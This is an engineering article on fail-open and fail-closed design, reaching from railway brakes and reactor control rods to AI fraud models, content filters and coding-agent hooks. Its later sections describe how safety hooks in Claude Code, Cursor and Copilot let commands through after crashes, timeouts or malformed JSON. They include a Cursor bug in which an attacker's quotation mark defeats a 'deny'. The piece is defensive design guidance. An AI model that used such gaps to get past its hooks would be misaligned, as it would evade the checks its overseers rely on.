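# Fail-Open and Fail-Closed Design for AI Components in Critical Pipelines

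## What do fail-open and fail-closed mean for an AI component?

A system fails open if it carries on without a part that has stopped working. It fails closed if it stops, or blocks whatever the part was there to handle. Engineers use these terms for valves, door locks and network equipment, but the same choice comes up wherever a system depends on an AI model, because the model can crash, take too long, or return text that the surrounding program cannot read.

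An AI component is a model, together with the code that calls it, that performs one step of a larger system, the host system. The host system calls the component and must act when no usable answer comes back. It also determines whether that step fails open or closed, because a crashed component cannot.

### A payment without a verdict

When a customer pays by card, a fraud model can estimate how likely the payment is to be fraudulent while the customer waits at the checkout. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* describes one such model, which scores payments from 0 to 99. By default, the payments company blocks those that score 75 or above. Because the customer is waiting, the check needs a deadline. Fraudio's *Fault Tolerance*, a guide for clients of the fraud-scoring vendor, suggests two seconds. If no score arrives in that time, the host system can approve the payment, decline it or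 hold it.

Fraudio advises clients to let a payment proceed by default after an error or a timeout, with one immediate retry first if there is time. Stripe seems to do much the same with its own model. When an error stops the evaluation, Stripe labels the payment's risk "unknown", and in the sample record the payment goes through with a message that something went wrong and that engineers know about it. Stripe uses a separate label, "not assessed", for payments that were never meant to be scored, for instance because the business opted out. Both cases look the same at the checkout, so only the label shows whether an intended check failed to happen.

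Declining every payment during an outage stops the fraud that the model might have caught, but it also turns away every honest customer. Some card platforms let the business choose what happens. Slash's *Authorization Webhook Overview* describes a system in which a business's own server, which might well run a fraud model, has 1.5 seconds to approve or decline a transaction on the business's cards. If the server is unreachable, replies late or returns an invalid response, the outcome depends on a configuration setting, where `default` treats the transaction as approved and `reject` declines it.

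The `default` setting can fail open for some purchases and fail closed for others. Slash still checks the balance and the spending limits, and the business can add a condition, such as allowing only purchases of up to $20 from one type of merchant. Slash then declines all other purchases, as well as any request that lacks a field the condition needs.

Another option is to hold the payment. Commonwealth Bank, in Australia, tells merchants on its payment platform to treat a timeout as an unknown result, and not to fulfil the order or charge again until they have looked up what happened. Those timeouts concern the payment itself, but a system can also hold a payment when a fraud score times out. Holding works for a parcel that ships tomorrow but not for a driver waiting at a toll barrier, and every held payment must eventually be approved or refused.

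A host system can also get its decision from a fallback, which may be an older version of the model, a rule, another model or a person. The card industry calls this stand-in processing. Marqeta's *Keeping transactions moving* explains that a processor approves or declines transactions using rules written in advance when the bank that issued the card cannot respond. In 2020 Visa introduced a version in which a deep-learning model draws on the cardholder's past purchases, so the fallback is itself an AI component.

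A silent fallback is one that starts without telling the people who rely on the component. Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* warns businesses that approve card purchases from their own servers not to treat a stream of approvals as proof that their server works, because Stripe's fallback rules can approve purchases while the server is down. In that case, a separate field in the record gives an error or a timeout as the reason for the decision.

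### Guards and producers

The fraud model is a guard, an AI component whose job is to approve or block something. A content filter on a chatbot is another. If a guard fails, times out or gives an unreadable answer, the host system has no verdict.

Guards are unusual because the host system already has everything it needs to proceed without them. A payment system, for example, has the card number, the amount and the merchant, so it can complete a payment without a fraud score. Failing open is therefore very easy, and the result looks like normal service. Failing closed is also easy, and either can happen without anyone having chosen it. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, a July 2026 post on the software engineering blog tianpan.co, describes a typical case. A chatbot's main model runs normally all night, but the safety classifier in front of it times out, an error handler turns the timeout into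 a refusal, and every request fails for forty minutes. The post presents this as a pattern rather than a documented incident, but the mechanism is plausible. Safety engineers would recognise it as a spurious trip, which is a protective stop caused by a fault in the protection when there is no danger.

Other AI components produce something the system needs, such as a route, a diagnosis, or a control setpoint. If a route planner returns nothing, there is no route to let through. To keep running, the host system has to get the missing output from another source or do without it, so "open" means something quite different for these components.

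The setpoint in a control loop is the clearest case of a host system that fails stale, meaning that it keeps using the last version known to work when new data or configuration is unusable. The Department of Energy's *Process Controls*, written for staff at US nuclear facilities, explains that a controller compares a measured value, such as a temperature, with a desired value, the setpoint, and moves a valve or heater to close the gap. Suppose an AI component picks the setpoint for a cooling plant every few minutes and then stops responding. The controller still works and still holds the last setpoint, so the plant keeps running on it unless someone intervenes. A handover to a person may also begin with an old value in place. On one type of control station in the handbook, switching from automatic to manual leaves the output at its previous value until the operator presses a button.

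How long an old output stays usable depends on how quickly conditions change. An old setpoint may work for hours in a building with steady conditions, while an old path for a moving car becomes unusable within seconds.

A host system can fail open past a producer only if the producer's step is dispensable or a fallback can fill it. Suppose a model moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. If the model returns nothing and the scan waits its turn, the host system has failed open, and the result is a delay. If the model's reading was the only one planned, the host system cannot fail open, because it has no diagnosis to proceed with.

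Whether a model counts as a producer depends on how the host system uses its output. A fraud model outputs a number, and a rule uses that number to block transactions. If an analyst used the same number to estimate next month's losses, the model would be a producer. Physical engineering has a close parallel to a producer that stops sending output. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2006) covers loss of the control signal as well as loss of power or air. A valve that has lost its signal may be in working order, with full air pressure, but have no instruction for which position to take.

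### Open valves, open circuits, open breakers

The terms are confusing because "open" has opposite meanings for valves and electrical circuits. A valve that fails open lets fluid through, while a circuit that fails open has a gap that stops current.

A valve's spring determines whether it fails open or closed. The Department of Energy handbook's chapter on *Valve Actuators* describes a valve that air pressure pushes closed and a spring pushes open. If the air supply fails, the spring opens the valve, so it fails open. A valve with the opposite arrangement, where air pressure opens it and a spring closes it, fails closed.

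Software circuit breakers, which sit between a program and a service that might be down, use "open" and "closed" in the electrical sense. In Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a closed breaker lets calls through and counts the failures. If too many calls fail within a set period, the breaker opens, and every call then fails at once without reaching the service. After a timer runs out, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a few trial calls through. If they succeed, it closes again.

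An open breaker in front of a fraud model stops payments from reaching the model, but it doesn't determine what happens to them. Microsoft notes that an open breaker can return a default value instead of an error. The system fails open if a programmer sets that value to "approve" and fails closed if the value is "decline". A design review can go wrong if some reviewers use "open" to describe the breaker and others use it to describe the failure policy.

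Security specialists consider "failing open" a defect. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, applies the term to a product that responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than other available states. MITRE traces the weakness to a wish to "fail functional", which keeps administration and support costs down. Process engineers, however, consider it good design for a cooling valve to fail open, because coolant keeps flowing.

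Several related terms describe other properties:

- Fail-safe: on failure, the system enters a safe state, the condition that its designers chose because it does least harm.
- Fail-secure: on failure, the system keeps access and data out of the wrong hands, as when a door stays locked. Many people use it as a synonym for fail-closed.
- Fail-operational: the system can keep performing a safety function after a fault, usually through redundancy.
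- Fail-silent: the component delivers either correct output or none.
- Fail-stop: the component halts before an error becomes visible to others, and the others can detect that it has halted.

### The answer that is wrong and looks fine

A failure policy works best with a fail-silent or fail-stop component, and AI components are neither. Even ordinary computers fall short. Fred Schneider, the computer scientist who defined the fail-stop processor in 1984, conceded in *Byzantine Generals in Action* that most real processors "are not even good approximations" of one. He worked around this by running the same program on several processors and halting them all when their results disagreed. With *k* + 1 copies of the program, the fail-stop guarantee holds only up to *k* faults, so no finite amount of hardware makes it complete.

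Halting when copies disagree relies on a healthy copy giving the right answer. A fraud model that has learned an incorrect pattern gives the same wrong score on every machine, so the copies agree and the system doesn't halt.

The code that carries out a failure policy runs only when the host system detects an error message, an expired deadline, or a reply in the wrong format. If a stolen card is given a low fraud-risk score, the score still arrives on time and in the right format, so the host system approves the payment as designed. Stripe cautions businesses that payments it rates as normal risk can still be fraudulent. Choosing to fail open or fail closed has no effect on those payments, because the failure policy never runs.

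Some bad answers include evidence that something went wrong. In a sample response from Fraudio, the request succeeds with a "green" recommendation and a score of 0, but a notes field records that default values replaced missing data. A host system that reads only the recommendation can't distinguish this from an ordinary approval, but it could treat the case as no verdict if it also read the notes.

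A component may not fail in its stated direction. *What if that “fail open” valve fails closed?* (2020), a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes a batch reactor that operators heated with steam and then cooled with chilled water through a fail-open valve. When the temperature began to climb, the operator checked the signal to the valve, which read "full open", but a mechanical linkage had failed and the valve was shut. The operator could not find the fault in the next seven minutes, and the emergency shutdown system dumped the reactor's contents into a containment pit. Nobody was injured, but there was a release to the environment.

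"Fail open" on the plant's drawings meant that the valve would open on loss of air or power, but the plant had lost neither. The operator's display showed the command, not the valve's actual position. Separate measurements of temperature and water flow revealed the problem, and a separate layer of protection ended it.

The choice between fail-open and fail-closed affects only the share *c* of a component's failures that the host system can recognise. Designers can raise *c* by treating suspicious answers as missing. They can reject values outside a plausible range, require a minimum confidence, or compare answers with those of a second model. Each of these tests will also reject some good answers, and under a fail-closed policy each of those rejections causes a needless stop. Failures that no test detects need other remedies, such as a better model, independent measurements, or people who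 check samples of the component's work.

### Safe for whom, and in what state

Whether a component should fail open or fail closed depends on the system it is part of. Under *UFC 3-430-11*, a US Unified Facilities Criteria standard for government facilities, a valve fails safe if it locks in place, opens or closes, whichever will cause "the least upset". In the batch reactor, the danger was overheating, so the cooling valve should fail open and the steam valve on the same heat exchanger should fail closed.

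The safer failure mode is harder to identify when people are affected than when only machinery is, because it depends on who or what needs protection. An electric lock that releases in a fire protects the people inside, while one that stays locked protects the property. When Stripe's fraud check fails and the payment goes through, the business carries the risk, since Stripe holds businesses responsible for the payments they accept, including fraudulent ones. Declining the payments instead would turn away honest customers and lose the business sales. The tianpan.co post makes a similar point about content filters. Ten minutes without one may be acceptable in a coding assistant, where the filter mostly catches accidentally pasted passwords, but unacceptable in a chat product that children use.

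Failing closed also assumes that the system is safe once it stops. This is nearly true for a card payment, because when the bank declines it, no money moves and the customer can try another card. But a car that fails closed by stopping in a motorway lane is in danger, which is why vehicle engineers speak of reaching a "minimal risk condition" and not just of stopping. An aircraft in flight cannot safely stop at all, so its designers have to make the function fail-operational or keep the AI component out of any essential role.

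## How did railways, reactors and locks settle which way to fail?

Engineers in these fields worked out which state would do the least harm, then built equipment that moves to that state by itself when it loses power or pressure. On Britain's railways, the idea met years of resistance and became law only after a disaster.

### Brakes that need pressure to stay off

In the first air brakes, a compressor on the locomotive pumped air down a pipe to a cylinder on each carriage, and the pressure pushed the brake blocks against the wheels. If a hose burst, the air escaped and the brakes stopped working.

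George Westinghouse's automatic air brake of 1872 reversed this. Each carriage has its own tank of compressed air and a valve that responds to the pressure in a pipe running the length of the train. While the pipe is at full pressure, the valve keeps the brakes off and the tank full. When the pressure drops, the valve sends air from the tank to the brake cylinder. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe, so a burst hose has the same effect as a driver braking hard. The whole train also stops if its carriages separate, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' page *#273 Westinghouse Automatic Air Brake*.

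The brake still depends on the air in the tanks, which can take eight to ten minutes to refill on a long train. A driver who brakes repeatedly on a long descent can use up that air. The emergency brake also needs a sudden drop in pressure, so a slow leak may not set it off. At Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013, an unattended oil train slowly lost its air after its compressor stopped, and it rolled into the town.

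British railway companies were slow to accept self-acting brakes. In an 1879 parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard, an MP named Baxter said that officials thought efficient brakes could have prevented or lessened 952 of the 1,234 accidents they had investigated between 1870 and 1876. But the chairman of the London and North Western Railway had told a company meeting that no man in his senses would risk a train with a self-acting brake.

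Other opponents had better arguments. Colonel Makins, who was connected with another railway, put the cost of converting all its vehicles at £75,000 to £80,000, plus several thousand pounds a year in upkeep, and noted that even Westinghouse's brake sometimes failed. A director named Tennant doubted that any brake could apply itself in every accident, because a broken axle might leave the brake mechanism untouched. He was right, since the automatic brake responds only to a loss of pressure. On the other side, Arthur Peel wanted the brake to act automatically and also wanted the driver to know the moment it stopped working properly, a requirement that a silent fallback does not meet.

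On 12 June 1889, an excursion train stalled on a hill near Armagh, in Ireland. Its brakes needed a vacuum created by the locomotive, so they released on the rear ten vehicles when the crew uncoupled the front of the train to take it ahead. A handbrake and stones under the wheels failed to hold the vehicles. They ran back down the hill into the next train, and 80 people died.

Tests afterwards showed that the handbrake alone should have held the carriages, so something had gone wrong with that too. The government's inspector concluded that an automatic brake would almost certainly have prevented the accident anyway. He had told the company much the same thing after a collision eleven years earlier. At the time of the disaster, only one engine and six vehicles in Ireland had automatic brakes that worked along the full train.

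The Regulation of Railways Act 1889 gave the government power to require brakes that apply themselves if anything interrupts their action. But *Fail-safe provisions in braking and application to A.P.T* (Peacock, 1968), a British Rail research report, observed that nobody had ever precisely defined "fail-safe" for railway brakes.

### Signals, control rods and valves

William Robinson, an American engineer, applied the same principle to signals in 1872. In his track circuit, a battery sends current along one rail, through a relay at the far end of a stretch of track, and back along the other rail. The signal can show clear only while the current holds the relay in place. When a train arrives, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, the current takes that shorter path, and the relay drops and sets the signal to danger. A flat battery or a broken wire also drops the relay, so the signal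 shows danger whenever there is no current to confirm that the track is empty.

With this design, trains sometimes stop for a fault when the line is clear. More dangerously, a stray wire can feed current to the relay, so that the signal shows clear with a train on the track. Railway engineers call this a wrong-side failure, and they can make it less likely by wiring the relay so that it would take two stray wires to hold it in place. The mechanical signals of the time could also wrongly show clear. At Abbots Ripton, in England, in 1876, snow and ice held signals at clear after signalmen had set them to danger, and 13 people died in the collisions that followed.

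Many nuclear reactors shut down in a similar way. Control rods absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. In a typical pressurised water reactor, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, and the rods fall in if the protection system cuts the current to the magnets or the power fails. In a boiling water reactor, the rods enter from below, so stored pressure pushes them up.

Stopping the chain reaction doesn't make a reactor safe, because radioactive decay keeps heating the core. Most existing plants need powered pumps to remove that heat, and no magnet or spring can replace them when the power fails. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling and three cores melted. Because a power loss that puts the rods in a safe state also stops the pumps, the cooling has to be fail-operational.

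Furnaces and chemical plants can often cut off the heat and maintain cooling using only spring-loaded valves, with a fail-closed valve on the fuel line and a fail-open valve on the coolant line.

### Doors and permissions

Building codes generally put escape ahead of security by requiring exit doors to open from the inside without a key. An ordinary magnetic lock on such a door has to release when the power fails, which also lets in anyone standing outside.

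An emergency exit avoids the conflict by keeping outsiders out while letting people inside leave, as in the shop example in Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a review of security rules. A mechanical bar on the inside can pull back the latch without electricity, and an alarm discourages people from using the door when there is no emergency. Software can divide cases in a similar way. When a business's server is down, Slash approves small purchases and declines the rest.

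The best-known version of the principle in computer security is "fail-safe defaults", which Saltzer and Schroeder described in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) and credited to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965. A system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. A programmer's mistake in such a system will probably lock out someone who should have access, and that person will complain. If the system instead allows everything its rules don't forbid, a mistake will probably let in someone who should have been kept out, and this may go unnoticed.

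This argument concerns both how quickly people discover a mistake and how much harm it does. It applies well to a chatbot's content filter. If the filter blocks everything, complaints arrive within minutes, but if it passes everything, the service looks normal. The argument is weaker when nobody sees the refusals, such as when an overnight job moves unscreened records to a folder that no one opens.

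Saltzer and Schroeder counted preventing an authorised user from using a system as a security violation, and one of their examples was an attacker causing a crash. An attacker who can crash a guard can shut down the service if the guard fails closed, or bypass the guard if it fails open. Saltzer and Schroeder also described their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a designer with a good reason can depart from them.

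### The arithmetic of redundant protection

Even a well-designed protection system can stop a process when nothing is wrong, or fail without anyone noticing until an emergency. Process engineers calculate both risks. Their main standards are IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511, which covers process plants such as refineries.

A pressure sensor that should shut down a plant when the pressure gets too high may lose that ability without giving any sign of trouble. The failure stays hidden until an emergency or the next proof test, a deliberate check that the protection still works. The rate of such failures is the dangerous undetected failure rate, *λ*.

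If engineers test the sensor every *T* years, the chance that it fails between two tests is about *λT*. The failure could come at any point in the interval, so on average it leaves the plant unprotected for half the interval. The average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the protection doesn't work when it is needed, is therefore about *λT/2*. With *λ* = 0.02 a year and a test every year, this is 0.01, so the protection would fail in one emergency in a hundred, and the plant would be unprotected for about 88 hours a year.

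A second sensor can make this better or worse, depending on how the plant combines the two signals:

- In one-out-of-two voting, either sensor can trip the plant, so the protection fails only if both are dead. At time *t* after a test, the chance of that is about *(λt)²*, and the average over the interval is *(λT)²/3*.
- In two-out-of-two voting, both sensors must call for a trip. One dead sensor defeats the protection, and the average doubles to *λT*.
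- In two-out-of-three voting, any two of three sensors can trip the plant, and any two dead ones defeat the protection. There are three possible pairs, each contributing *(λT)²/3*, for a total of *(λT)²*.

If a system trips when *k* out of *n* channels signal a trip, then *m* = *n* − *k* + 1 unresponsive channels are enough to prevent the trip. *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the average probability of failure on demand as about *C(n, m)(λT)ᵐ/(m + 1)*, where *C(n, m)* is the number of ways to choose *m* channels from *n*.

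Spurious trips follow the opposite pattern. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, explains this with two shutdown valves, one after the other on a pipeline, both normally open. Either valve can stop the flow in an emergency, but either can also close when nothing is wrong, so the second valve doubles the number of false trips.

Suppose each channel gives a false trip signal *s* times a year and takes *R* years to repair. If two signals must agree, a false trip requires a second channel to give a false signal while the first awaits repair, which is rare. The table uses *λ* = 0.02 a year and *T* = 1 year as before, with illustrative values of *s* = 0.1 a year and *R* = 0.01 years, or about 88 hours. It assumes the channels fail independently.

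| Voting | Probability of failure on demand | Result | Spurious trips a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | λT/2 | 0.01 | s | 0.1 |
| One out of two | (λT)²/3 | 0.00013 | 2s | 0.2 |
| Two out of two | λT | 0.02 | 2s²R | 0.0002 |
| Two out of three | (λT)² | 0.0004 | 6s²R | 0.0006 |

One-out-of-two voting protects best, but it causes a false trip every five years, compared with every ten for a single sensor. Two-out-of-two voting almost eliminates false trips but is twice as likely as a single sensor to miss an emergency. Two-out-of-three voting keeps both false trips and missed emergencies low, which is why plants often pay for a third sensor.

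Too many false trips can make a plant less safe. Ye points out that operators who stop trusting the protection may bypass it, and that every restart is another chance for human error. IEC 61511 therefore requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate, although neither standard gives a formula for calculating it.

The choice between failing open and failing closed affects the calculation when the plant's diagnostics detect a dangerous failure. Ye adds these failures to the spurious trip rate if the plant stops in response, while they add to the time without protection if it keeps running.

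The same choice comes up when a proof test finds a failed channel. Lundteigen and Rausand analyze a one-out-of-two system that takes a month to repair. If the plant keeps running with both channels disconnected, the repairs add 0.00146 to the probability of failure on demand, about 57 times as much as hidden failures do. Stopping the plant for the repair adds nothing to that probability but loses a month's production. Keeping the working channel in service is a good compromise, because the plant then loses protection only if that channel also fails during the month.

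### When the channels fail together

Two sensors of the same make on the same pipe may both clog, or the same technician may calibrate both wrongly. *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems*, a report by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, discusses the root causes of such failures, the coupling factors that connect the channels, and possible defences.

Common-cause failures are usually included through the beta factor, *β*, which is the share of failures that affect every channel at once. They act like failures of one extra part that can defeat the whole system, so they add *βλT/2* to the probability of failure on demand. For one-out-of-two voting, that probability becomes *((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2*.

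With *β* at 10%, this rises from 0.00013 to 0.0011, and nearly all of it comes from common causes. A second sensor makes the protection only nine times better, compared with 75 times if the two were independent. Two-out-of-three voting goes from 0.0004 to 0.0013. Lundteigen and Rausand use a lower failure rate in their own two-out-of-three example, where common causes account for about 87% of the total. The share is larger because a lower failure rate reduces independent double failures more than it reduces common-cause failures.

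Common causes also produce spurious trips. If 10% of false signals affect all channels, two-out-of-two and two-out-of-three systems both trip falsely about once a century, rather than the once in thousands of years shown in the table.

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) sets out the full IEC 61508 formulas, which add terms for detected failures and repair times, and a separate beta factor for failures that diagnostics detect. Without detected failures or repair time, they reduce to the simple versions here.

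Testing more often can reduce the probability of failure on demand more than adding a second sensor does. The probability is about 0.0008 for a single sensor tested monthly, compared with 0.0011 for a pair tested yearly with a beta factor of 10%. These figures assume that the test takes almost no time, finds every hidden failure and leaves the sensor as good as new.

### What carries over to AI components

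The arithmetic applies fairly well to an AI guard that crashes without warning. The host system can proof-test the guard by sending it a test request every minute, so a crash would stay hidden for only half a minute on average. A test request with a known answer can also detect a filter that has started approving everything, but it can't find every input that the model gets wrong.

How often the host system needs the guard also matters. Lundteigen and Rausand recommend using the probability of failure on demand to measure protection that a plant needs less than once a year, while a busy content filter may receive harmful requests every second. Multiplying the number of harmful requests by the fraction of time the filter is down still gives an estimate of how many get through. But the estimate will be too low if attackers caused the outage, or if they notice it and send more requests.

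A reactor's control rod has a known safe state, and gravity pulls it there without any instructions. Software has no equivalent of gravity, but a programmer can imitate the track circuit by letting an action go ahead only after a fresh approval arrives. A crash, timeout or broken connection then blocks the action. This works well for a bank transfer, which can usually wait, but not for a system that has no safe way to stop. It also doesn't protect against a model that approves an action it should block, much as a track circuit doesn't protect against a stray wire that holds its relay in place.

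Plants can estimate a part's failure rate, *λ*, because they have many similar parts and long records. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a part with two hidden failures per million hours would pass about 56 yearly tests before it failed one. A site with 25 such parts would find a failure about every two years, so evidence builds up slowly even there.

An AI component's crashes and timeouts are easy to count, but their rate can jump when traffic rises or the provider releases a new version. The rate of wrong answers is harder to measure, because someone has to find out what the right answers were. That rate also depends on the inputs, and a fraudster chooses inputs that the model is likely to get wrong. The error rate on last year's payments may therefore be a poor guide to this year's, even if the model hasn't changed.

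**Independent channels.** Running a fraud model on three servers protects against the failure of one server, but not against the model's own errors, which all three copies share. For those errors the beta factor is 1, and two-out-of-three voting is no better than a single copy. Using different models should lower the beta factor, although their errors may still be correlated, and an outage at a shared cloud provider would stop them all. With *λT* = 0.02 and a beta factor of 50%, adding a second model that can block a payment on its own reduces the probability of failure only from 0.01 to 0.005, and it adds more false alarms.

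## How do AI components fail, and how does code decide what happens next?

An AI component can fail in at least eight ways that the host system can detect. When it does, a few lines of error-handling code determine whether the system continues or stops. Programmers often write those lines just to prevent a crash, without considering which of the two the system should do.

### What each failure looks like from outside

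Many components reply in JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields, such as `{"risk_score": 12}`.

| Failure | What the host system receives |
|---|---|
| Refused connection | A network error, usually within milliseconds |
| Exhausted quota | An error code for too many requests or an unpaid bill |
| Timeout | Nothing before the deadline |
| Truncated output | The beginning of an answer |
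| Invalid JSON | A complete reply that the parser rejects |
| Missing or out-of-range value | Valid JSON with no score, or a score of 140 on a scale that ends at 99 |
| Refusal | A sentence such as "I can't help with that" in place of a verdict |
| Input the model cannot process | An error about the length or file type, or an answer based on part of the input |

Any network service can refuse a connection, run out of quota or time out. A refused connection leaves time for a retry or a fallback, while a timeout uses up the whole deadline. An immediate retry rarely helps when the quota has run out.

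A language model can also fail by reaching its output length limit before it gives a verdict, if it writes a long explanation first. Asking for the verdict first avoids this, but the model then has to decide before it has written out its reasoning.

Refusals are hard to handle because they may be most common on the inputs that matter most. A content filter built on a general-purpose model might refuse to discuss a request for bomb-making instructions instead of classifying it. If the host system only searches the reply for the word "harmful" and doesn't find it, the request goes through.

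A document that is too long for the model usually produces a clear error. The result is worse if the calling code silently shortens the document to fit, because the model returns a normal-looking verdict based on only part of the text.

Error messages can be misleading. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists twelve types of error that can end a model's turn in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, including rate limits, billing problems, output that reached its length limit, and "unknown". Before version 2.1.267, Claude Code reported a failure to load cloud credentials as a server error or as "unknown", although waiting for a server to recover doesn't fix a missing credential. In October 2026, Anthropic fixed a bug that replaced an API error with "prompt is too long" and made Claude Code condense the conversation unnecessarily. A failure policy therefore has to cover errors that the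 host system can't identify or misidentifies.

### Directions that nobody chose

In this short program, a payment system asks a fraud model for a verdict:

```
try:
    verdict = fraud_model.check(payment)
    if verdict == "decline":
        return block(payment)
except Error:
    log("fraud check failed")
return approve(payment)
```

A timeout sends the program to the `except` branch, which writes a log entry. The program then continues to the last line and approves the payment. Without the `except` branch, the timeout would end the program before it reached that line, and the system would fail closed. A programmer who adds error handling to keep the checkout from crashing can therefore accidentally make the system fail open.

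A default value can have the same effect:

```
score = reply.get("risk_score", default = 0)
if score >= 75:
    block(payment)
else:
    approve(payment)
```

Here a missing score becomes zero, the lowest risk on a scale like Stripe's, so the payment goes through. On a scale where low scores mean danger, the same default blocks the request. Some website owners found this when the internet company Cloudflare gave all their traffic a bot score of zero.

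A faulty calculation can also produce NaN, a special value that means "not a number". In most programming languages, `NaN >= 75` and `NaN < 75` are both false. The program above would therefore approve the payment, but a program that approves only when `score < 75` would block it, even though the two programs give identical results for every score that is a number.

The third example involves a hook, a small program that a coding agent runs at set moments, such as before each command. This hook can return "allow", "deny" or "ask", where "ask" means that a person should decide:

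```
allowed = true
switch hook.verdict:
    case "allow": allowed = true
    case "deny":  allowed = false
if allowed:
    run(command)
```

If the hook returns "ask", neither case applies, and the command runs because `allowed` started out as true.

Cursor, an AI code editor, had a bug with the same effect. *Capability Matrix*, the documentation for a tool that adapts hooks to several coding agents, reports that Cursor 3.x silently treated "ask" as "allow" up to at least version 3.2.16. The tool converts "ask" to "deny" for those versions.

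Cursor's *Hooks* now lists "ask" as a valid answer for shell commands. But Cursor doesn't enforce it in the hook that runs before any tool, and treats it as "deny" when an agent tries to start a helper agent. GitHub also treats "ask" as "deny" in the cloud version of its Copilot agent, because no user is there to answer.

All three programs work correctly when the guard returns an answer the programmer expected, so ordinary tests won't reveal whether they fail open or closed.

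### Exit codes in Claude Code

Claude Code can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, and a hook can check each command before it runs. Most of these hooks are ordinary scripts, but one type uses a Claude model to decide whether to allow the command, which makes it an AI guard.

When a script ends, it passes a number called an exit code to the program that started it. By a long-standing convention, 0 means success and any other number means failure. Claude Code interprets the code differently:

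- Exit code 0 means that the hook worked, and Claude Code applies any decision in its output.
- Exit code 2 blocks the command.
- Any other code normally means that the hook failed, and the command goes ahead.

A script that exits with 1, the most common failure code, doesn't block the command unless it also prints a valid denial. If someone mistypes the script's path, the hook never runs, and every command goes ahead with only an error notice in the transcript. A script that times out, by default after ten minutes, doesn't block the command either.

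A command that gets past a failed hook still goes through Claude Code's normal permission rules, which may ask the user to approve it. The failed hook therefore matters less for a user who reads each approval request than for one who has turned them off. By contrast, Claude Code's built-in action classifier can deny a command when the classifier produces no verdict.

Exit codes can also block by accident. *Hook Exit Codes*, a community guide, warns that a syntax error in a Bash script produces exit code 2, so a typo in a hook can lock the whole session. Python also exits with 2 if its script file doesn't exist, whereas Node.js, which runs JavaScript, exits with 1. A missing file can therefore block every command if the hook uses Python and none if it uses JavaScript. For a few hooks, including those that run when Claude finishes a task, Anthropic doesn't let exit code 2 block if the only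 output is an error about a missing file.

On Windows, a failed hook can block a command if Claude Code doesn't find Git Bash, a command shell that comes with Git for Windows. After the user installs Git for Windows, the same failure can let the command through.

Claude Code 2.1.295, available by October 2026, lets users avoid this uncertainty by setting a hook's `onFailure` option to `"block"`. Claude Code then blocks the command if the hook can't start, times out, returns invalid JSON or exits with a code other than 0 or 2. Anthropic suggests testing the setting by pointing the hook at a missing script and asking Claude to run a harmless command, which Claude Code should block. In November, Anthropic extended the option to hooks in its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents.

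Claude Code treats a script's output as plain text if it starts with an opening brace but doesn't end with a closing one, and plain text doesn't count as a failure. So if a script exits with 0 and its denial is cut off halfway, the command goes ahead even with `onFailure` set to `"block"`. Using exit code 2 for denials avoids the problem, because it blocks the command whatever the output contains.

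The option also doesn't affect hooks that run when Claude is about to stop. Blocking at that point sends Claude back to work, and because Claude can't repair a hook that won't run, failing closed could keep it working indefinitely.

Other coding agents have similar defaults. *Codex CLI Hooks* (2026), a third-party guide to OpenAI's agent, says an operation proceeds if its hook crashes, times out or returns invalid JSON. Copilot is stricter about crashes. The table compares the defaults for scripts that check an action before it happens.

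| Coding agent | Script crashes | Script times out | Reply is invalid JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Usually proceeds | Usually proceeds | Usually proceeds |
| Codex CLI | Proceeds | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| Cursor | Proceeds | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| GitHub Copilot | Blocks | Proceeds | Proceeds |

"Proceeds" in the Claude Code and Copilot rows means that the action continues to the normal permission checks.

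When a hook times out, Copilot lets the action proceed, even if a company's administrators installed the hook as policy. GitHub explains that a slow or unreachable hook must not silently block work. That concern is reasonable, but a timeout provides no more information about the command than a crash does. Copilot also lets actions proceed when a hook that runs on a web server returns an error, so moving a check from a local script to a server can change whether it fails open or closed.

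Fail-open defaults make sense for many hooks. Programmers use some hooks to tidy code or collect statistics, and a broken formatter shouldn't stop anyone from working. But the same default often applies to the script that blocks dangerous commands.

### The denial that Cursor couldn't read

A bug report on Cursor's forum, *beforeShellExecution hook*, describes a script that was supposed to stop the agent from running `git push`, which uploads code to a shared repository. If a command contained those words, the script returned JSON with the decision "deny" and a message that quoted the command.

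This worked for a plain `git push`. The user then tried a longer command that committed changes with a message and pushed them. The command contained quotation marks and line breaks, which must be escaped in JSON. The script copied them in unescaped, so its reply wasn't valid JSON. Cursor 2.5.17 couldn't parse the reply and ran the command without a warning.

The script had recognised the command and made the right decision, but the decision did not get back to Cursor. A Cursor employee confirmed the problem and called failing open "the wrong default" for security hooks. As a workaround, the user had suggested building the reply with `jq`, a program that escapes special characters correctly.

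This kind of failure is more serious than a random crash because the command itself causes it. A hook that fails on only one command in a thousand is still unreliable if that command is the dangerous one. An attacker who knows about the flaw can trigger the failure by adding a quotation mark. An AI guard has the same weakness if its surrounding code pastes the text under review into a JSON reply, or if a long input leaves too little room for the verdict.

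By default, Cursor lets an action proceed when a hook fails. Users can set `failClosed` to true to block the action after a crash, a timeout or invalid JSON, and Cursor recommends this for security-critical hooks that control calls to outside tools. However, one security scanner's Cursor integration sets `failClosed` to false, with a five-second time limit, according to its documentation, *cursor hooks api*.

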